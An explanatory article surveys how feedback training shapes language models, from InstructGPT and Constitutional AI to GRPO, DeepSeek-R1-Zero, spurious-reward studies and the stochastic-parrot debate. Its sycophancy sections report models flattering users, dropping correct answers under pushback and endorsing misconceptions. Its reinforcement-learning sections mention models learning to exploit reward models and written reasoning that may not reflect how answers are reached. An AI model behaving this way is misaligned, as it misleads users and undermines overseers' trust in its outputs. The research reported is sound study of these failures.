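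Feedback on some requests also changes how a model responds to unrelated ones. More than 96% of the data was in English, but InstructGPT could follow some instructions in French and answer questions about code more reliably than GPT-3, though it often replied in English to a request in another language. Training also made it worse at some standard tests of translation and reading comprehension. A larger $\beta$ did not fully reverse these losses. Mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning worked better, though gaps remained. These gains and losses show that feedback does more than reweight the answers to the requests that raters judged.

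Ouyang and colleagues specify whose preferences the model learned. The raters were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers and judged requests from OpenAI's customers. To save money, the researchers had only one contractor judge most comparisons. The raters' instructions may also have had unintended effects. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories and attributed some of them to experts. The researchers suspect that it hedged so much because they had told raters to reward humility, and that it accepted the false premise because few training requests contained one.

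### Corrections, principles and mixed rewards

A comparison records which of two answers was judged better, but not what was wrong with the other, such as an incorrect date in its third sentence. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) uses written corrections instead. A person writes a comment on an answer, the model produces several revisions with the comment in its input, and a scoring function picks the revision that best incorporates the comment. The model is then trained to produce such revisions from the original request alone, so the comment affects the weights only through the improved answer.

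The method depends on how well the model can already act on a correction in its input, because a model that can't do this produces no good revisions to train on. In a test that asked models to remove offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT succeeded 38.5% and 35.6% of the time. The next-largest versions, with about 6.7 billion parameters, succeeded 8.7% and 5.4% of the time.

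Developers can also use a language model in place of the human rater. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which people write down principles and a language model judges which of two answers fits them better. Developers then train the reward model on these judgements, as they would on a person's. People still decide what counts as good, but by writing a page of rules instead of making thousands of individual choices. Companies combined the two approaches early on. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 used human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness.

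A model's judgements can come close to a person's. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers. It agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, by a measure that gives half credit when only one side declares a tie. Crowd workers agreed with each other 82% of the time, and the researchers with each other 78%. This makes AI graders a practical and much cheaper substitute, but a grader can agree with raters and still be wrong. If it shares their bias toward fluent, confident writing, it will agree with them very well and pass that bias on to models trained on its judgements.

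By 2025, commercial training no longer relied on a single reward model like InstructGPT's. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is trained. OpenAI first fine-tunes the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning with many reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct (which developers can sometimes check automatically), helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI acknowledges that the weights of these signals shape the result, but doesn't disclose them. DPO is still in use among developers who release their models openly. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examines the OLMo-2 and Tülu-3 models after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO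 and at release, which was possible because the developers published each version.

### What approval teaches

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means seeking a person's approval in ways that the model's developers don't want, typically by agreeing with the person at the expense of the truth.

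In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on May 2, it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

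Changing only the weights on the two signals can reverse which answer training favours, as an invented example shows. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 point above a flattering one on the main signal but 1.5 points below it on the thumbs data. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the candid answer leads by 0.75 points. With equal weights, the flattering answer leads by 0.25. If the two answers started out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds at the optimum go from about 1,800 to 1 in favour of the candid answer to about 12 to 1 in favour of the flattering one.

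OpenAI's checks failed for a related reason. Its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't detect sycophancy. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and outsiders can't check it because only the company has the training records. But the company was admitting its own mistake, and its explanation fits what researchers had already measured.

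In 2023, Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five gave more positive comments on an argument, poem or mathematical solution when the user claimed to like it. When a user suggested a wrong answer, even tentatively, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When challenged with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants could correctly say who wrote each of 15 famous poems, but they often went along with a user who credited one to the wrong poet.

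To find out whether raters had encouraged sycophancy, the team took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's human comparison data and had GPT-4 label them on 23 features, such as truthfulness and tone. They then used a simple statistical model to predict the raters' choices from the labels. Other things being equal, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs. This was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful answers, so training on their choices would encourage sycophancy only where truth and agreement with the user conflict.

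The team then created such conflicts with 266 common misconceptions. The Claude 2 reward model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the problem, because the persuasive answer was the best of 4,096 attempts and the correction had no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it above the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who had no internet access and could reward only what seemed true to them, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

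This evidence does not show that sycophancy originates in human ratings. Some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. Using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two forms of sycophancy. Later studies disagreed about its origin, with some finding base models as sycophantic as their successors and others finding hardly any sycophancy in base models.

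Yao and colleagues trace part of this disagreement to the usual measure, which counts how often a model changes its answer. Suppose a base model gives the right option a probability of 0.5 and a wrong one 0.3, while the finished assistant gives them 0.8 and 0.1. The right option's lead, measured as the difference between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities, is 0.5 in the base model and 2.1 in the assistant. If a user's hint lowers both leads by 1.5, only the base model changes its answer. The researchers therefore measured the lead and the hint's effect on it separately, in 13 versions of open models from five families.

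They found two behaviours with different origins. The first was deference to claims in the prompt. Every base model showed it, and a professor's claim shifted the answer more than an unreliable person's did. Next-token prediction should produce this, because in ordinary text a professor's statement that the answer is B is good evidence that B comes next. The second was giving in during a conversation. When the user objected without offering a reason or an alternative, base models largely kept their answers, but every version with further training dropped correct answers more often than its base model did, at every level of certainty. When the objection named another option, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones, which a system weighing evidence would not do.

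Some of the trained versions had only gone through supervised fine-tuning, so comparisons by raters can't be the only cause of giving in. Imitating polite, apologetic example answers might be enough to start it, although the experiment didn't test this. The models were small, with 7 or 8 billion weights, and the questions were multiple-choice. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) observe in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that sycophancy research measures changes in answers without asking how people perceive them. A user who asks "Are you sure?" may be right to doubt the answer, and might see some of what a test counts as sycophancy as ordinary courtesy.

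### Whether feedback changes only style

A few tens of thousands of requests and under 2% of the computation were enough to make InstructGPT behave very differently from its base model, so perhaps the base model already had the abilities InstructGPT showed. Zhou and colleagues proposed a general version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and later training teaches it which kind of format to use with users.

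They tested it by doing as little later training as possible. They fine-tuned a Meta base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 requests with responses, about 750,000 tokens in all, without reinforcement learning, and called the result LIMA. On 300 new requests, people judged LIMA's answers to be as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, those of Google's Bard 58% of the time, and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. The team also examined 50 of LIMA's answers and found that 88% met the request. LIMA could hold a conversation although no training example was a dialogue, and adding just 30 dialogues made it much better at this.

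This is good evidence that a base model needs few examples to start behaving like an assistant, but weaker evidence that later training adds only style. People still preferred GPT-4 in 57% of cases, and because they compared answers as wholes, they could easily have missed differences in accuracy or reasoning. LIMA also relied on human feedback, since many of its examples were top-voted answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly objects that this line of research shows that superficial methods work to a degree, but not how much of the change is superficial.

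Critics also point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with long further training. They argue that if the capability were already there, a few examples should be enough to reach the maximum. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, respond that the two sides lack a common definition of "capability", and propose measuring information instead. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many hard tasks need only a short program if the program can use a pretrained model's weights. Nobody can compute the shortest length, but the length of any program that reaches the score is an upper limit on it. The team built such programs from compressed training examples, small sets of weight changes and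 compressed prompts.

The researchers tested school mathematics, translation and following instructions. For some of these tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance, while the weights of a 7-billion-weight model take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. This supports the hypothesis in its new form. But getting the best performance out of a model that had only been pretrained typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes, whereas a model with further training reached the same level with programs several orders of magnitude shorter. Both sides can cite these results, because strong performance was within reach after pretraining and the later stages made it much more accessible. The comparison takes those later stages together, so it can't isolate the contribution of human judgements.

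Training can add little information and still change a model's behaviour in important ways. The instruction "answer every question falsely" takes up about 30 bytes, but a model that followed it would be wrong about everything. Calling such changes "style" confuses the amount of information that training adds with the importance of what it changes.

Several results described above are hard to call stylistic. InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 when summarising or answering from a given text. Further training made models abandon correct answers when a user objected. In Lupyan's preliminary tests, explicit judgements about grammar seemed to emerge with fine-tuning. In each case the base model may well have had the information already, as the assistants had the names of the poets. Training changed whether the model used that information in its answer, and so whether a person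 relying on the answer received a true statement or a false one.

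## Training on answers that can be checked

A reward model estimates what people would approve of, and people sometimes approve of false answers. Some tasks allow a more reliable score. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run a piece of code on test cases, and give 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Researchers call training on such scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It requires problems and a checker but no example solutions. Companies used RLVR to build "reasoning models", which write out long solutions before they answer. They began to release these models in late 2024.

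### Scoring attempts against one another

For each problem, the model samples a group of attempts and the checker scores them. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempts and lowers that of the tokens in the failed ones. The usual rule for how strongly to do this is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls the dominant algorithm for this kind of training. Each attempt $i$ gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

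$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each failure gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so a success gets a larger advantage when it is rare.

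| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model already solves sometimes. A group of 16 attempts contains at least one success about 28% of the time if the model succeeds on 2% of its attempts, but 0.16% of the time if it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts.

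The rule also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a wrong step in an attempt that happens to reach the right answer gets the same boost as the valid steps around it.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-documented example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025 and again that September in *Nature*, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The team started from a base model and skipped supervised fine-tuning. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for using the right format. Each step used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. As in RLHF, training penalized the model for moving away from a reference model, but the penalty was weak, and every 400 steps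 the team replaced the reference with the latest version of the model. The penalty therefore limited how fast the model changed more than how far it eventually moved from the base model.

During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the model answered each problem repeatedly and the team took the most common answer. Both final figures are well above the average human contestant's score.

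The written reasoning also grew longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward didn't depend on length. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the training alone, but they also report that performance and length both jumped because they doubled the maximum length of an attempt, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, at step 8,200. The reasoning increasingly included alternative approaches and checks of earlier steps, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. In an attempt at an equation with nested square roots, the model wrote "wait" three times, wrote of an "aha moment" and started again from the first step.

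R1-Zero was a poor assistant. It mixed English and Chinese, and scored 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well people would like its responses. DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for users, scored 87.6% after DeepSeek added written examples and reward models for helpfulness and safety. The team avoided reward models for mathematics and code, because a language model trained for long enough learns to produce answers that a reward model overrates. A rule that compares the final answer with the correct one is much harder to exploit, but no such rule exists for judging essays.

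Guo and colleagues say that the model developed its strategies autonomously, but also that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, which this training unlocks. It matters which description is right, because if the training only makes the model draw more often on what it picked up from text, a critic who thinks that a base model recombines patterns has little reason to think differently about R1-Zero.

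### One attempt or 256

A model's accuracy on a single attempt can't distinguish a new ability from an old one that has become more reliable. Researchers try to separate them with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

To estimate it for a real model, they draw $n$ attempts, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the correct ones, $c$. The estimate is the chance that a random selection of $k$ of these attempts includes a correct one:

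$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if training on checked answers adds abilities, the trained model should solve problems that its starting model can't solve even with many attempts. They compared models with 7 to 32 billion weights, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, before and after such training. The trained models did better on one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. The table shows one case, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights that the team trained on 2,000 competition problems and also tested on 821 others.

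| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 training steps. After that, accuracy on the training problems kept rising. On new problems, the model's score rose 3 points when it had one attempt at each problem, but fell more than 4 points when it had 256.

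On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues also found that, for two of these problems, the base model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability per token as its own most likely attempts. They conclude that the base model limits what this training can achieve. By contrast, a model trained to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts, so pass@k can detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve.

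The pattern has exceptions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, models trained with six different algorithms all slightly outscored the base model when given 256 attempts at each problem, though every score was above 96%, which left little room for difference. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model didn't.

### How much a rare success proves

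A model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts has a pass@k of $1 - 0.98^{256} \approx 99\%$ when given 256 attempts, about the same as a model that nearly always succeeds.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves each on 2% of its attempts. The trained model solves one on 90% of its attempts and never solves the other.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
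| 16 | 28% | 50% |
| 64 | 73% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model has lost the ability to solve the other problem, but it is odd to say that it gained nothing on the problem where its success rate rose from 2% to 90%. If a longer task consists of ten steps of that difficulty and every one has to be right, the trained model completes it 35% of the time and the base model about once in $10^{17}$ tries. For a task like that, being reliable at each step is the same as being able to do it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that enough random typing would eventually produce any solution, but reply that 128 or 1,024 attempts are within practical reach. That cut-off is sensible but still a choice, so whether an ability was "already in the base model" is a matter of degree.

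A model can also reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems themselves. In a set of school mathematics questions, the base model had answered 25 of these problems and gave valid reasoning at least once for 24 of them. The trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME, after the team removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model gave valid reasoning at least once for 5 of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 of 6. These numbers are small, but they suggest that luck does not explain the base models' results.

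It is hard to judge whether reasoning is valid. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct calculates how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The method is right, but the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later uses 805 where it needs 905. The two errors cancel, so the model gets the right answer, 73.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (a 2025 paper) proposes a stricter measure, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and argues that the training does promote correct reasoning by this measure. This could happen even though the checker evaluates only the answer. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts reason validly and 18 of those reach the right answer, while only 4 of the other 80 do. The checker rewards 22 attempts,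 and 82% of them reason validly, compared with 20% of all attempts. Training on the rewarded attempts should therefore improve the reasoning on average. But this is also compatible with the claim that the training only selects, since the model could already produce valid attempts before the training.

The experiments by Yue and colleagues were also short, and they leave open whether much more training would take a model beyond what it could do at the start. Nvidia's ProRL (2025) argued that it does, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training that follows a curriculum. The group-relative rule gives some reason to expect this. A model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, but if practice on easier problems raises its success rate on that problem from zero to 2%, it can start to learn from it.

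### Making new skills out of old ones

A cleaner experiment would use skills that researchers taught the model, so that they know what it could do beforehand. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, did this with functions that transform strings of letters. One function, $f$, might reverse a string, and another, $g$, might double its first letter. To find $g(f(\text{milk}))$, a model that knows both has to produce "klim" and then "kklim". Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine functions it already knows, and count this as a new skill.

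Others have found the same thing only under certain conditions. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, often to above 69% accuracy on each, but left out every problem that required two of them together. The models then mostly failed on those combined problems. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

Training on combined problems works better. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next. After training on these pairs, a model with 4 billion weights solved 69% of three-problem chains, compared with 40% after ordinary training. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78% and 58%. Some of this gain may come from familiarity with the chained format, but scores on ordinary tests also rose. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models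 under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but practicing those skills separately was not necessarily enough for models to combine them.

*Select and Improve* (2026) comes closest to finding the limit. Its problems were chains of small calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. If the supervised examples included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. If they included none, reinforcement learning on the same longer chains achieved nothing, even though the model could do each part by itself. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. A possible explanation is again the group-relative rule, because a model that has never seen a chain may fail every attempt at a long one, leaving no success to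 reinforce.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, looked at the structure of solutions instead of counting correct answers. In the game Countdown, the player has to reach a target by combining given numbers, such as making 26 from 3, 5 and 7 with $3 \times 7 + 5$. A solution's structure depends on which operations use the results of others. After reinforcement learning, the models could handle more numbers than in training and produce structures they had not been trained on, though some lopsided structures stayed difficult. This is hard to describe as repeating stored solutions. It fits the view that a model can recombine parts it already has in new arrangements, which critics and defenders can both accept. They disagree about whether to call the result a new ability, and Yuan and colleagues have a point that people acquire many skills in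 the same way.

### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward, including wrong ones, and measured its improvement on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| the correct answer | 29.1 |
| the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
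| the correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| nothing (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| the required format | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so most of this gain must have come from something the model could already do. One candidate is its habit of working through problems in computer code. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post by one of the researchers, about 65% of the model's solutions used code before training and over 90% did after training with spurious rewards. For this model, more frequent use of code was associated with higher accuracy.

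*Spurious Rewards* points to clipping, a part of GRPO that keeps each update small, to explain how random rewards can favour a model's existing habits. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion, say 20%, clipping ignores rewards that would push it further but still acts on those that would push it back. A token with a probability of 0.1 can reach the limit on either side, at 0.08 and 0.12. A token with a probability of 0.9 can fall to its lower limit of 0.72 but can't reach its upper limit of 1.08, because no probability exceeds 1. For likely tokens, clipping therefore limits only decreases, so on balance random updates strengthen what the model already tends to do. The effect should matter much less for DeepSeek-R1, because DeepSeek set the limit at 1,000% instead of 20% in its first round of reinforcement learning.

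Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the unreliable results to this contamination. On problems the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) tries to locate the layers through which spurious rewards activate memorised answers. However, it treats every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes much of what it sets out to show.

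Contamination can't be the full explanation either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that, as far as its researchers could tell, Qwen had not seen, and found that random rewards mainly changed how widely the model spread its probabilities. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The outcome depended sharply on whether the string followed an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. Apparently the instruction was enough to bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforced.

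Researchers also dispute how large the gains were. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, in a critique of several such papers, argue that the researchers understated how well the starting models performed, and that training should at least beat a prompt containing a few worked examples, which requires no training. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, notes that the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025 and regards the cause as an open question. It advises distrusting any benchmark older than the model. That caution applies to R1-Zero's headline result, since the AIME 2024 problems were public before DeepSeek released the base model. But the base model solved only 15.6% of them, so if it had memorised the answers, it could rarely produce them.

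The Qwen result shows that a model's score can rise sharply without the model learning anything from the reward, and a developer who reports such a rise needs to rule this out. The result doesn't show that models never learn from correct rewards, which did better than random ones even on this model and were the only ones that worked reliably on the clean problems.

### Whether written reasoning ends the parrot comparison

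Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, accept that "stochastic parrot" was an apt description of earlier language models but think it no longer fits those that reason in writing. Unlike a parrot, a reasoning model gains information from its own output, because everything it writes becomes part of its input. To multiply 17 by 24, it can write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, and then it only has to add the two results. It can also detect an error in an earlier step. Kempt and Lavie cite a theoretical result that transformers, the type of network behind current models, can solve strictly more kinds of problems if they can write out intermediate steps.

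They then make the philosophical claim that reasoning is the ability to solve problems or produce new information, and that it can be purely behavioural. If imitating a person thinking aloud leads a model to a solution it would otherwise have missed, the imitation is itself a form of reasoning. People also apply methods they have learned by imitation without understanding the principles behind them.

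Kempt and Lavie don't think that these models understand what they write, and they describe the reasoning as brittle and ungrounded. Someone who holds the original view, that a language model strings words together without reference to meaning, can agree with nearly everything they say. They object to the parrot metaphor mainly because it will lead people to underestimate what these systems can do and the risks that come with it. They may well be right, but that is a reason to choose a different metaphor, not evidence that the words mean anything to the model.

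A critic can also reply that reasoning text is itself a form that models learn. In worked solutions, forum threads and lecture notes, people often say "wait" and start again, and a base model learns to predict such passages like any others. The solution about the town's residents supports this, since a base model with no training on checked answers wrote that the number of residents can't be negative and that it would re-evaluate the problem. Yue and colleagues cite several studies that trace this kind of reflection to pretraining. On this view, DeepSeek's training made a familiar kind of text more frequent because that text tended to come before correct answers.

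This explains where the phrases come from better than it explains what they do. In the multiplication, the model has seen the string "340" many times, but the final answer depends on whether it is the right string. Training also doesn't simply push the text towards ordinary human prose. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, the reasoning became easier to read, but performance fell slightly.

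Some evidence also suggests that the words in a model's written reasoning sometimes matter less than they seem to. Kempt and Lavie mention a 2024 experiment in which meaningless filler tokens could replace the reasoning without any loss of accuracy, on a task the model couldn't do without one or the other. The extra tokens gave the network room for more computation. On tasks like that one, reading the model's reasoning would not reveal how it reached its answer.

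## The case that language models only repeat patterns

The best-known argument that language models don't understand language is based on their training data. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, published it in 2020. The leading models are much stronger now, but if the argument is sound, their better performance doesn't refute it.

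### Learning a relation from one side of it

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents. The intents concern things outside language, whether physical, like the window in "Open the window!", or abstract, like a bank account. They argue that a language model learns only by predicting strings, so its training data contain the expressions but none of the intents. Nobody can work out how two sets of things are paired by looking at only one of them, so they conclude that a language model can't learn meaning, no matter how much text it processes.

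If someone tears the English column off a phrase book, ten foreign phrases could go with ten English ones in 3,628,800 ways, and the remaining column fits all of these pairings equally well. A thicker phrase book wouldn't help, because it would only add more phrases to pair up.

Bender and Koller argue that a model can't learn even the conventional meanings of words from text, let alone what a particular speaker intends. They say a conventional meaning must come with some way of testing it against the world, which the text doesn't supply. They also stress how much a listener adds. In one of their examples, "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon for the camera", the listener has to work out that "a Napoleon" is a pose with one hand inside the coat.

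The argument's weak point is the claim that one side of the relation reveals nothing about the other. This is true of the phrase book, because the order of its phrases doesn't depend on what they mean. But in ordinary text, words occur together partly because of what they mean. Bender and Koller accept this and grant that models learn a "reflection" of meaning, for example that two words are similar. They reply that knowing "rope" is similar to "string" doesn't connect either word to a rope. Anyone who thinks a word's meaning lies largely in its role in inference will find much more meaning in that reflection.

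The argument has two well-known predecessors. One is Harnad's symbol grounding problem, in which a reader has only a dictionary in an unknown language. The other is the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle described in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following rules in books. People outside think that someone in the room understands Chinese, but according to Searle, neither the person nor anything else in the room does. Searle assumes that the answers are perfect, while Bender and Koller think that a system trained only on form would eventually make mistakes that reveal its lack of understanding. Part of their case is therefore a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

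### The octopus and the Java program

Bender and Koller tell a story to show how such a system would fail. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and type messages to each other over an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and in time learns to predict B's replies very accurately. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

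At first this works, because most of the messages are small talk, which has a social purpose and only needs to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it has noticed that they appear in similar contexts to "mango" and "nail", and that B often answered such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may be happy with the reply, but only because she assumes that the person at the other end means something by it.

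Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. To help her, O would have to connect her words to real sticks and bears and then reason about them. O can't do that, so A would discover the deception if she survived.

Bender and Koller tried the bear problem on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. They wrote the start of a story in which a survivalist gives advice and had the model continue it five times. In one version, the survivalist advised punching the bear with a stick and running to the store, and in another, strapping the sticks to one's chest and running away.

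They also consider whether O could reply well enough without understanding if it had enough text. They think it couldn't, because people always have new things to say, so O would need to memorise infinitely many replies. That argument rules out a system that looks up stored replies, but a neural network doesn't work that way.

The bear problem requires inventiveness as well as knowledge of what words mean, so Bender and Koller add a simpler case. They define the meaning of a program in the Java programming language as the function from its inputs to its outputs. Suppose a language model trains on all the valid Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, but never sees a compiler or any examples of inputs with their outputs. Someone then asks it to run a program. Bender and Koller agree that this test is ridiculous and unfair, and say that this is their point, because the training data don't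 contain what the model would need. In their parallel case for English, a model trains on text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

Bender and Koller cite research on how children learn in response to the objection that children learn a language just by hearing it. Dutch-speaking children who choose to watch German television don't pick up German from it. In another study, English-learning infants learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart when a Mandarin speaker played with them, but not when they heard recordings. These findings are good evidence that children need interaction, but weaker evidence about language models, which process far more words than a child ever hears and needn't learn in the same way.

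### What "stochastic parrot" meant

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot", in which "stochastic" means involving chance. Most of the paper is about the risks of building ever larger models, such as their energy use and the prejudices in unchecked web text. It also repeats the argument about form, defining a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how they combine and without any reference to meaning.

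A model that stitches together pieces of its training text is a stochastic parrot by this definition, even if it never repeats a sentence from that text. A low rate of copying therefore doesn't refute the charge. Bender and colleagues distinguish newer models from n-gram models, noting that the newer ones use much longer passages and can stay on topic for several paragraphs.

Even so, they call the results only "seemingly" coherent, because they think the reader supplies the coherence. When people talk, each keeps track of what the other knows and wants. Readers do the same with a stranger's text, forming a rough picture of who wrote it and why. They can't help doing this with a model's output too, although no writer had anything in mind.

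One of the paper's examples shows the harm this can do. A Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, which automatically translated it as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. Israeli police arrested him. The translation was fluent, so its readers took it for what he had meant.

The paper's second argument is that, unlike a person's claims, text from a model can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for it. In a footnote, Bender and colleagues deny that guiding a model's output towards a certain style or topic amounts to communicative intent. They suggest that one way to tell the difference is to ask whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of what the system produces.

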